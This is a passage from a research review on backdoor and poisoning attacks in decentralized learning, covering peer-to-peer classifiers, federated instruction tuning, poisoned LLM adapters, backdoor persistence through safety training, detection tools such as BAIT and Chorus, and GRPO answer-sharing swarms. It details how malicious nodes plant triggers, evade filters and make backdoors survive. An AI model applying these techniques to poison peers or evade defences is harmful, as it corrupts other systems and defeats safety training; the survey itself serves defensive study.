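Backdoor defences can fail even when nodes hold similar data. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark of these defences for networks without a server, tested an attack called IBA, which optimises its trigger to evade filtering. On traffic signs, with a version of Krum as the defence, the attack's success rate in the worst-hit honest node was 4.6% when the data were evenly spread and 84.1% when they weren't. On CIFAR-10, it reached 77.5% even with evenly spread data.

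One could also restrict the direction of a change instead of its size. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, a method that keeps an adapter's changes at right angles to directions known to matter for safety. When 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, attacks on models with an ordinary adapter succeeded 94–96% of the time. SaLoRA lowered this only to 84% for a Llama model and 88% for a Qwen model, presumably because directions it doesn't protect also matter. When the training data was harmless, the Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with the ordinary adapter, so SaLoRA looks more useful against drift than against poisoning.

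### Three malicious nodes among sixty

Syros and colleagues did an early study of backdoors in peer-to-peer learning. Most of their networks had 60 nodes, three of them (5%) malicious, and the usual task was recognising handwritten digits. The attacker wanted every honest node to assign any image with the trigger to one particular class. By the end of training, the models classified 97% of clean images correctly and 99% of the images with the trigger as the attacker wanted. Testing them only on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

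The attack also worked on CIFAR-10, in a network of 30 nodes with three malicious ones. Accuracy on clean images reached about 70%, and the attack succeeded nearly every time. Uneven data made the attack more effective, because when only a few nodes hold most of the images of a class, fewer honest nodes can send updates that counteract the malicious ones.

Syros and colleagues then tested which nodes would be most useful to an attacker. While the models' accuracy was still in the low 90s, attackers in well-connected positions were about twice as successful as attackers in random ones. After the models fully converged, the attack succeeded equally well from any position. An attacker who could see only a fifth of the network still reached 98%.

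### Hubs and sparse networks

The scale-free network was the most vulnerable of the three kinds in the study, where a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. A malicious hub reaches a large part of the network directly in every round, and its neighbours soon spread the backdoor to the rest.

The theory of robust gossip suggests a second reason for concern. Its guarantee requires a low b (the weight of Byzantine links) and a high μ2 (the connectivity of the honest nodes), but an attacker who takes over hubs can raise b and lower μ2 at the same time.

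Link weights help only a little. Under plain averaging, a node with five neighbours gives each of them a weight of 1/6, even if one is a hub with 40 links. The weights that Gaucher and colleagues recommend would reduce the hub's weight to 1/41, but a malicious hub could raise it back to 1/6 by claiming to have only five links.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hubs, however. The scale-free network had 576 links, the small-world network (tight clusters joined by some shortcuts) had 360, and the random network had 166. With more links, each malicious node reaches more peers, whether or not there are hubs.

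Bouchiha and colleagues found a different order. On a simple task, recognising physical activities from smartphone sensors, the attack without any defence peaked at 97.8% in the worst-hit node of a ring, compared with roughly 88–95% on networks with hubs or shortcuts and 65.3% on a network of 50 nodes with ten links each. The attackers didn't know the network's shape, so they couldn't choose the hubs. Each node's merged model was half its own and half its neighbours', so a malicious neighbour supplied a quarter of the merged model in a ring and a twentieth when there were ten neighbours. An attacker's neighbours are therefore more exposed in sparse networks, while hubs are most dangerous when the attacker can choose its position.

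### Clipping peers more tightly than oneself

In the study by Syros and colleagues, the attack still succeeded every time against a trimmed mean. Clipping all updates, including the node's own, to a single limit of 0.25 reduced attack success to 40%, but accuracy also fell sharply. Looser limits restored accuracy, but attack success rose again.

They concluded that a node should trust its own update more than its neighbours', and set a limit of 1 for the node's own update and 0.1 for each peer's. In a network with 10% malicious nodes, this reduced attack success to zero after 200 rounds, with 96% accuracy.

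If a node has 12 neighbours and averages all 13 updates equally, one malicious neighbour can move its model by at most 0.1/13, or about 0.008, in a round. The node's own update can move it ten times as far. But clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so an attacker who pushes the same way for 200 rounds can move the model by up to about 1.5 in total. The defence therefore depends on the node's own training and its other neighbours' updates to outweigh this steady push.

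Clipping also limits what a node can learn from honest peers. The models learned more slowly, and on CIFAR-10 tighter limits reduced accuracy more, although according to the paper's abstract the defence does not reduce accuracy. On that task, the nodes also had to train without clipping for about the first 50 rounds, which left the attacker unrestrained, because otherwise their models might never have become similar enough for averaging to be useful. Syros and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

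### What later tests changed

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues tested the two-limit defence again, on a network of 16 nodes with three neighbours each. They compared it with their own method, Argus, and with an ideal defence given the identities of the malicious nodes. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on clean images, followed by attack success. The CIFAR-10 data are moderately uneven.

| | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | TinyImageNet (photographs) |
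| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal defence | 54.7% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |
| No defence | 43.2% / 72.4% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| Two-limit clipping | 38.4% / 24.9% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
| MultiKrum | 47.4% / 15.1% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| Argus | 53.3% / 1.7% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |

Two-limit clipping left the models less accurate on clean images than no defence, and the attack often still worked. The test was harder than the original because two of the 16 nodes (12.5%) were malicious, and a single malicious neighbour makes up a third of a node's peers. The researchers also kept the limits of 0.1 and 1 instead of tuning them for the new models. The results therefore show that limits which worked on one task can fail on another, but not that clipping can't work.

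In Argus, each node checks an incoming model for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct a trigger that would make the model misclassify images. It then compares the result with those from the sender's other neighbours. The reconstructed patterns are similar if the backdoor is real, but don't match if uneven data caused a false alarm. Without this comparison, nodes rejected more than 80% of updates when the data were very uneven.

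The attack in this experiment wasn't especially stealthy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, which an ordinary test would probably have revealed. On FEMNIST its success rate was almost perfect, and it lowered clean accuracy by only about four points.

A single attacker can also spread a backdoor to honest nodes. In a further run with one malicious node and no defence, attack success exceeded 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours and averaged about 60% over all honest nodes. Assuming the honest nodes could reject three quarters of the malicious updates, the average was still 34%.

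Bouchiha and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 13 defences on a network of 20 nodes, 15% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread data, IBA succeeded at least 67.7% of the time in the worst-hit honest node, whichever defence was used. The least accurate honest node still classified between 81% and 85% of clean images correctly, depending on the defence. Averaged over all attacks and data sets, the weakest defence was self-centred clipping, a practical form of ClippedGossip, with 68.5% attack success. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind ClippedGossip, which doesn't cover images with triggers.

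Defences designed for a server also did worse without one. On the activity-recognition task, a method called SPP suppressed the attack when a server ran it, but attack success reached nearly 100% when each node ran it alone. Bouchiha and colleagues point out that a node sees too few updates to judge reliably what is normal. The node also compares updates with its own model, which gradually absorbs the backdoor, so malicious updates start to look normal.

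### Unsafe clients and a repair at the end

All of these experiments used fairly small classifiers. For language models, much of the evidence still comes from systems with a server, such as the federated instruction tuning studied by Ye and colleagues (2024). Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests using example requests and answers. In that study, three of the ten clients were malicious, and their updates did not stand out from the rest. They used no trigger and made the merged model less safe on harmful requests in general.

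Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the merged model instead of identifying the clients that damaged it. After the last round, the server trains the shared adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe ones. The examples can come from an existing data set, another language model, or the damaged model itself, prompted with a reminder that the harmful requests are dangerous. The table shows results for one combination of ordinary and unsafe data.

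| | Answers judged safe by a model | Answers that passed a string-matching safety test | Helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 82.9% | 4.19 |
| Three of ten malicious | 26.0% | 49.8% | 4.14 |
| Repaired with an existing data set | 44.2% | 68.7% | 4.11 |
| Repaired with another model's examples | 84.2% | 77.3% | 4.23 |
| Repaired with the model's own examples | 72.9% | 62.7% | 3.73 |

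The attack barely changed the helpfulness score, so anyone who watched only that score would have missed the damage. The best repair raised safety above its original level as measured by the judge model, but left it slightly below that level as measured by string matching. In the worst of the four data combinations, the attack cut the share of answers judged safe from 43.3% to 5.8%. Repair with another model's examples raised it to 72.5%, while repair with existing data raised it only to 13.3%. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, the attack cut the share from 54.6% to 9.4%, and repair raised it to 82.1%.

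This remedy relies on the server because it assumes that there is one merged model, that training ends, and that a trusted party makes the last change before release. In a network of agents that keep learning, each node would have to repair its own copy, and the next merge could damage it again. Repairing after every merge would take much more computation than the training itself, since each client trained for only ten steps per round and the repair took 500. Shorter repairs may be enough, since repairs of 100 to 500 steps all improved safety considerably when the model supplied its own examples. But those examples contain no triggers, so the repair's success against a general loss of refusals doesn't show that it would remove a backdoor.

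### Poisoned adapters

Newer models were just as vulnerable. When Tao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers judged safe fell from 75.8% to 20.8% with two in ten clients malicious, and to 7.7% with five in ten. Over the same range, the helpfulness score rose from 2.72 to 3.34. A network that judged updates by their effect on helpfulness would have accepted these.

An attack can also add refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* found that a poisoned adapter, despite its small share of the model's parameters, could make a model refuse requests on chosen topics and behave normally on others. An attacker could use this to censor a subject or treat one group of people worse than another. The defences in that study did not detect the attack. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests would also miss it, because the model still refuses all of those.

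Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied refusals of this kind in a network of language models that swap adapters directly. One of the 16 nodes was malicious, and its backdoor made a model refuse any harmless request that contained a trigger word. Across two models and two data sets, the attacker's neighbours refused 48–63% of such requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. The rate reached 78% in the worst-hit honest node, compared with about 5% without an attacker. That node behaved almost normally for the first twelve rounds before its refusals rose steeply, so testing the nodes in round ten would have revealed little, even with the trigger word.

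Their defence, Chorus, tests how an adapter behaves. The receiving node shows the model an example in which an unusual word leads to a refusal, and counts how often the model copies that refusal on a new request containing the same word. Models with a refusal backdoor copy it far more often, even though the word isn't the attacker's real trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter pool their scores and decide by majority. A second test looks for refusal sentences that the adapter seems to have memorised. In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's updates and the second missed 8%, but together they missed none. Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, and no honest node exceeded 10%.

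For comparison, the researchers adapted AlignIns, a method that flags adapters whose parameters deviate from the others in sign or direction. It rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones. Chorus rejected at most 4.7% of the honest adapters. This is good evidence that a language model's behaviour can reveal a backdoor that comparing parameters misses.

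Chorus succeeds partly because its tests target a known kind of behaviour. Both tests look for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that made an agent comply with harmful requests, which is the greater danger to a safety constraint. The method also requires most of every node's neighbours to be honest. An attacker who can add fake nodes or choose its position in the network could break that condition around some nodes while controlling only a small minority of the whole network.

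## How long a backdoor survives further learning and safety training

Expelling a malicious node doesn't remove the backdoor from neighbours that have already learned it, and those neighbours go on training and merging their models. The backdoor might wear off through ordinary further training, or through safety training, which uses examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Even if one node gets rid of it, its peers may pass it back. Most experiments address only one of these possibilities.

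### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how much of a backdoor's effect remains after the attacker stops or after further training. Let S(t) be the attack success rate t rounds after the attack ends. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports S(t) after 40, 80 and 120 rounds. Another measure is the share retained, S(t)/S(0). *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) measures lifespan, the number of training steps for which the success rate stays at or above a threshold, set at 50%. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses a much weaker standard, counting an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still behaves measurably differently from an unpoisoned one after later training.

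Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time when the attack ends, 60% after 100 rounds and 45% after 200. After 100 rounds, it has kept two thirds of its original success rate. If its lifespan is the number of rounds before the success rate falls below 50%, it lasts between 100 and 200 rounds, or more than 200 if the threshold is 40%. If an unpoisoned model also gives unsafe answers to 20% of the same prompts, the backdoor added 70 percentage points at first and 40 after 100 rounds, so it has kept 57% of its effect.

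Rounds are also a poor unit for comparing studies, because a round may contain five batches of training data in one system and sixty in another.

### Early results with image classifiers

Before 2025, most research on backdoor persistence was on image classifiers in federated learning. Studies usually found that updates from honest participants weaken a backdoor once the attacker leaves, but some backdoor designs lasted much longer.

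*PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) confined a backdoor to parameters that later training hardly changes. Over 5,000 rounds after a single poisoned update, its success rate averaged 10.5 times that of a conventional backdoor inserted at the same point, and 6.4 times that of a conventional backdoor that the attacker had kept renewing until then. These figures compare success rates, not how long the backdoors lasted. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, they also imply that the first conventional backdoor had almost vanished, with an average success rate of at most about 9.5%.

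Part of PerDoor's advantage may come from its triggers rather than from how well the model retains the backdoor. The triggers were slight changes to an image, calculated to fool the model, and such changes often fool other versions of the model too. PerDoor's triggers kept working reasonably well over later rounds even when the attacker did not adjust the selected parameters.

Liu and colleagues compared their attack, FCBA, with an earlier one called DBA. Both split a trigger among several malicious participants, but FCBA uses many more combinations of the trigger's parts. The table shows each attack's success 120 rounds after it ended.

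| Data set | FCBA | DBA | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5% | 64.6% | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 79.5% | 70.7% | 8.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.8% | 1.0% | 56.8 |

The advantage of more than 50 points comes from one data set. On CIFAR-10, the older attack, DBA, lasted nearly as well. FCBA also spread its poison across 14 malicious participants and 14 rounds, while DBA used the same total amount across four participants and four rounds. DBA's backdoor lasted longer when Liu and colleagues spread its poison over 14 rounds, so repetition seems to explain some of the difference.

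### Ordinary fine-tuning of language models

A developer can poison a language model before release, and users may then fine-tune it on their own data without knowing it is poisoned. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2025) simulated this with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The simulated users trained the model first on clean examples of the backdoor's target task, then on tasks from other fields. Existing backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness, while P-Trojan, which the researchers had designed to persist, retained more than 99%.

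Their explanation concerns gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the model's error on the clean task and g_b the gradient of its error on the backdoor task, where a low error means that the backdoor works well. A small training step on the clean task moves the parameters by −ηg_c, with η the step size. This changes the backdoor error by approximately

−η g_b · g_c

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g_b · g_c is positive and the backdoor error falls. Ordinary training then strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data never contains the trigger.

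In a sentiment classification test, the gradients for a conventional backdoor had a cosine similarity of 0.20 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. These results fit the explanation only partly, because 0.20 is also positive, so by the formula the conventional backdoor should have become slightly stronger. The formula holds only for small steps, and Cui and colleagues measured the similarity at the model's last layer, not across all its parameters, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how long a backdoor will last.

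The result still matters for agents that keep learning, because an agent that practises the same job every day may be maintaining a backdoor tied to that job. Cui and colleagues also found that methods to stop a model forgetting old tasks, such as mixing old examples into the new data, tend to preserve the backdoor.

Backdoors can also fade unevenly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Its success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early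 test would have ranked them in the wrong order, and no single half-life describes both curves. With only three such curves, the paper draws no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

### Does safety training remove it?

Ordinary training erodes a backdoor only by accident, but safety training directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. However, the safety examples don't contain the trigger, so the model may learn to refuse harmful requests only when the trigger is absent.

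*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning can survive later safety training. Zhang and colleagues objected that the attacker in that study had unrealistic control, with a whole fine-tuning stage on large amounts of malicious data. They tested an attacker who could only add documents to the text used in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training.

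They trained models of up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages, first training them on good answers and then training them to prefer better answers to worse ones. Both stages included safety examples. The attacker had four aims:

- to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger
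- to make it reveal its confidential instructions when it saw a trigger
- to make it comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger
- to make it favour certain products or believe certain falsehoods, with no trigger needed

Three of the four backdoors survived chatbot training, all but the one for complying with harmful requests. Poisoning even 0.001% of the data was enough for the gibberish backdoor to survive. The three may have survived because chatbot training has little to do with them. For example, training a model to refuse politely doesn't teach it which brand of printer is better. The compliance backdoor still had some effect in the example that Zhang and colleagues print, where the trigger made a seven-billion-parameter model begin to comply and then lapse into nonsense.

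A 0.1% share here means 100 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs far fewer. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250-document attack worked on the largest models even though they had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

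By analogy, adding honest peers may dilute poison less than one would hope. However, the poisoned documents were scattered throughout training, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how little poison can plant a backdoor than of how long the backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training after an attack, and the attack's success rate fell to near zero.

Safety training was less successful in an experiment on a model that several parties trained together. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on conversations about finance. They divided its layers into four equal parts, as if four nodes each held one. A malicious node held the second part. It could change only its own layers and had no direct access to the model's input or output text.

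After fine-tuning with the attack, the model answered 94% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning without it. Its error on the finance data had hardly changed, so the other nodes would have had little sign of the attack. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts after the whole model was given safety training.

In that attack, the malicious node had added the backdoor in small portions during training. When it added the whole change at the start instead, safety training erased it. The change made at the start also had more time to wear off before safety training began, so the difference may not be due to gradualness alone. However, Liu and colleagues also found that poison spread over more rounds lasted longer. If gradual backdoors are more durable, rules that limit the size of each update have the drawback of pushing attackers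 towards them.

Ersoy and colleagues used a single model rather than a gossip network, and nobody else held a copy of the attacker's layers that could have diluted the change. A malicious node in a gossip network, however, can alter every layer of the model it sends, so it is hard to say which attacker has the advantage.

For deployed agents, the timing of an attack may matter more than its size. Poison added during pre-training has to survive all the later training that turns a raw model into a safe chatbot, whereas a malicious peer acts after the developers have finished that training. *Sleeper Agents* and the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues are closer to this second situation, and in both the backdoor could survive further safety training.

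### Finding and removing a backdoor

If a node can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, it could search its model for backdoors and remove any it finds. The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, in which research teams competed to identify poisoned models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods.

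Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would set off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models in the competition grew. Argus, the defence for gossip networks that reconstructs image triggers, uses trigger inversion.

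BAIT, the most successful detector for language models in TrojAI, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns that each word strongly predicts the next, so it tends to complete the sentence when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and flags the model if it assigns any continuation a suspiciously high probability. In the competition's language-model round, BAIT separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. Over a wider set of 125 models, its average score was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

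But the same report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. Both statements can be true because the poisoned models in BAIT's tests each had a fixed target text. A backdoor that makes an agent comply with any harmful request produces a different answer each time, so there is no fixed sentence to recover. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which a search through short phrases would not find.

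Models also develop weaknesses similar to backdoors without an attacker. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural Trojans and note that attackers can exploit them too. In a peer-to-peer network, nodes could expel an honest neighbour because a detector found a natural Trojan in its model.

Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting it. According to the report, removing one completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. Existing methods correct the model's parameters, reject suspicious inputs, or alter inputs to disable a trigger. They reduce the threat but leave the defender unsure whether anything remains. Only correcting the parameters helps the rest of a gossip network. A node that only rejects or alters inputs may protect its own users, but it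 still sends the backdoored model to its neighbours in the next round.

### Can peers infect a cleaned node again?

Suppose, optimistically, that a node can remove a backdoor completely. A toy model shows what may happen when it goes back to merging with infected peers. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let s be the strength of the backdoor in the node's model, with 0 meaning none. In each round, the node's own training removes 5% of the strength and its peers add 0.02:

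s ← 0.95s + 0.02

The backdoor's strength stops changing when the loss equals the gain, so 0.05s = 0.02 and s = 0.4. It settles there whether the node starts out clean or heavily infected. In a freshly cleaned node, the strength returns to about 0.2 after 14 rounds and 0.36 after 45. Cleaning the model every five rounds keeps the strength below 0.1, but only for as long as the cleaning continues.

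If the peers stop adding to the backdoor, its strength decays by 5% a round and halves in about 14 rounds (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). A more persistent backdoor, which decays by 2.5% a round, settles at a higher strength of 0.8 while the peers keep adding to it, and takes about 27 rounds to halve after they stop.

This model treats the peers as an outside source of the backdoor that never runs out. But if the attacker has gone and the infected peers are honest, they can pass on only what they have. Suppose four honest nodes, all linked to one another, each have a backdoor strength of 0.4, and one of them is cleaned. Plain averaging brings every node to 0.3, and the 5% decay lowers this to 0.285. The cleaned node loses most of the benefit in one round, although the other three are better off. If the nodes go on cleaning one model per round, the strength is still about 0.10 after all four have had a turn.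 If they all clean their models in the same round, before the next merge, it falls to zero. Coordinating repairs would therefore help a network, but this is difficult without a server.

A backdoor's strength in the toy model is also different from its success rate. Behaviour can change abruptly as parameters change gradually, so a backdoor at half strength might work nearly every time or hardly ever.

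Seddik and colleagues analysed a similar contest with a random process. In their system, a model's owner picks one outside trainer at each step, who is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p. The backdoor becomes active after τ malicious steps. It falls below the threshold only after π + 1 honest steps in a row, and a single malicious step in between restores it fully. On average, an active backdoor therefore lasts for

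(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p q^(π+1))

steps. For a CIFAR-10 classifier they estimated that τ is 2 and π is 27. If a tenth of the trainers are malicious, the formula gives about 181 steps, even though a backdoor that nobody renewed would be gone after 28. The time until it becomes active again is between 10 steps, if honest training leaves the attacker's partial progress intact, and 100 steps, if one honest step wipes it out. The backdoor is then active between 64% and 95% of the time. With one malicious trainer in a hundred, the range is 0.3% to 25%.

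Their experiment had a much larger share of attackers, one half. Honest training alone left attack success at 99.5%. When the owner also checked a random tenth of the steps and became less likely to choose trainers caught cheating, attack success fell to 7.2% and computing time rose by less than 3%. The defence depends on one owner who schedules all the training and can verify any step, so a gossip network can't simply adopt it. But the calculation supports the toy model's main lesson, that occasional new doses can sustain a backdoor that would otherwise fade quickly.

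### What is known about gossip networks

Biswas and colleagues, who developed Argus, ran one of the few persistence experiments with real gossip. In their undefended network of 16 image classifiers, a single attacker spread a backdoor for 100 rounds, stopped for 80, and then resumed. During the pause, average attack success among the honest nodes fell by only 30 percentage points, and it rebounded quickly when the attacker returned. If success was near 60% when the pause began, as in their uninterrupted run, it took about 80 rounds to halve, compared with 14 in the toy model. But each node trained on only five batches per round, so 80 rounds amounted to 400 steps per node.

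The same researchers saw a second sign of persistence while setting up two-limit clipping, which has an unprotected opening phase. On handwritten characters, the backdoor spread during that phase and remained afterwards, so they left the phase out.

Expelling attackers at least stops them from sending more poisoned updates. In Argus, a node stops using a neighbour's updates after two confirmed rejections in a row and permanently expels the neighbour if another follows within three rounds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, nodes wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest updates and accepted 20% of malicious ones. From these rates, Biswas and colleagues calculated that after 50 rounds a node has at most a 0.02% chance of having expelled a given honest neighbour, and less than a 0.01% chance of still being connected to a given attacker.

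This calculation assumes that honest updates are rejected only by chance. But an honest neighbour that has absorbed the backdoor carries the same trigger as the attacker, so several nodes could reconstruct the trigger and confirm one another's suspicions of that neighbour. Permanent expulsion would then remove the attacker's victims, and might disconnect parts of the network that could have recovered.

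The detector also can't clean models that are already infected. In a hard test where four of eight fully connected nodes were malicious, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time at the end of training. Biswas and colleagues expected further rounds without the attackers to lower that rate, but did not run them.

There is even less evidence on gossip for language models. Experiments have tracked a backdoor as it spreads through a network of language models that exchange adapters, but no published study seems to have measured how long it lasts after the attacker leaves, or how much of it remains after the nodes go through safety training. It also appears that no one has cleaned one node, returned it to infected peers and recorded how quickly the backdoor came back.

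## When agents share answers instead of weights

When a neighbour sends written answers instead of weights, a node can read and score them before training on them. Scoring is the weak point, because an answer can pass every test the node runs and still teach its model something unwanted.

### Scoring a group of answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts at a task and makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can usually judge success by comparing the final result with the known one or by running tests. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the checking program gives each answer i a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

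A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer gets 0.58. If all four are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are right.

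### Dividing the work

Writing so many answers takes a lot of computing, but nodes can easily split the work. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes two ways to do so. In the vertical arrangement, each node picks its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each. In the horizontal arrangement, all nodes work on the same questions, and each contributes part of every group. The experiments used four nodes, with 32 questions per round and 12 answers per question. Each node wrote 12 answers to each of eight questions in the vertical arrangement, or three answers to each of the 32 in the horizontal one.

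Each node then sends its answers to all the others. It scores all the collected answers itself and trains its own model on them as if that model had written every one.

Answers take up much less space than weights. A round of 384 answers, each at most 1,024 tokens long, comes to less than two megabytes of text, while the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters take up about three gigabytes.

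### RL Swarm

The company Gensyn built RL Swarm, a system of this kind that anyone with a suitable computer could join. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* describes the first version, in which every node ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The nodes solved school mathematics problems, criticised one another's solutions, voted on which solution the majority would prefer, and then wrote a revised answer.

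*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method for such swarms, SAPO (Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization). A node broadcasts some of its questions, each with the true answer, its model's attempts, and information on how to check them. Other nodes select from these shared attempts, add their own, compute the rewards locally and update their models. If a node uses only its own attempts, SAPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on one machine.

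They tested it on eight copies of a model with half a billion parameters, which practised logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Each copy trained on eight questions per round.

| Own questions / questions from peers | Total reward over all nodes and rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 8 / 0 | 562 |
| 6 / 2 | 854 |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 / 6 | 946 |

Nodes that trained on an even mix of their own and peers' attempts earned 94% more reward than nodes working alone. Some of that gain may come from selection, since nodes discarded peers' attempts with zero advantage before choosing which to use, while nodes working alone trained on all their own attempts. With six of eight questions from peers, rewards swung up and down as models learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse ones, and that the pool deteriorated because each node added too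 little to it.

The researchers at first also gave a separate reward for formatting answers the way the checking program expected, but they soon dropped it because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. This habit was useful, but it shows how quickly habits can spread along with correct answers.

In a public test with thousands of nodes, the swarm helped one small model and made little difference to a stronger one. Nodes chose peers' answers at random, and Amico and colleagues left filtering answers from untrusted peers to future work. According to Gensyn's *How It Works*, RL Swarm switched to programming tasks in November 2025, and a frozen model predicted whether each solution was correct and assigned the reward. Gensyn has since paused the system, according to Gensyn's *Overview*, but volunteers can still run their own swarms.

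In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models of different designs improved by sharing checked answers during training. The models did 3.6% better on average than with a comparable method that used twice as many answers.

### One score for every word

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token. If five tokens in a hundred-token answer form an irrelevant sentence, a positive advantage makes them more likely along with the arithmetic.

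This does little harm when a model learns only from its own answers. Its verbal habits appear in both right and wrong answers, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so their effects on a habit tend to cancel. A malicious peer can break this balance by sending unwanted text only in correct answers.

Suppose a group of 12 answers includes three from a malicious node, all correct and all beginning with the same odd phrase. Honest nodes wrote the other nine, and three of those are correct. Since half of the 12 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the answers that begin with the phrase add up to 3, while those of the honest answers add up to −3 (3 from the correct ones and −6 from the wrong ones). Training therefore favours the phrase, even though it has nothing to do with solving the problem.

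If the honest nodes get eight of their nine answers right, the advantage of a right answer falls to 0.30 and the phrase receives only 0.9 in total. This kind of attack should therefore work best while the honest models are still bad at the task. When Blagoev and colleagues repeated their attacks on models twice as large, most of the attacks took longer to succeed, which roughly fits this pattern.

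Scoring each step of a solution separately doesn't necessarily help. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that come after it. An irrelevant opening sentence would then get credit for every good step in the solution.

### One malicious node in four

Blagoev and Ersoy work at Gensyn, which had built the kind of system they were testing. In the main experiments, three of four nodes were honest, and all of them trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models for 100 rounds. The researchers ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. The attack success rate was the share of the honest nodes' answers that contained the unwanted content.

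| Unwanted behaviour | Arrangement | Effect on honest nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant phrase in mathematics solutions | Horizontal | Nearly 100% of answers within about 40 rounds |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Program code that loads an outsider's library | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

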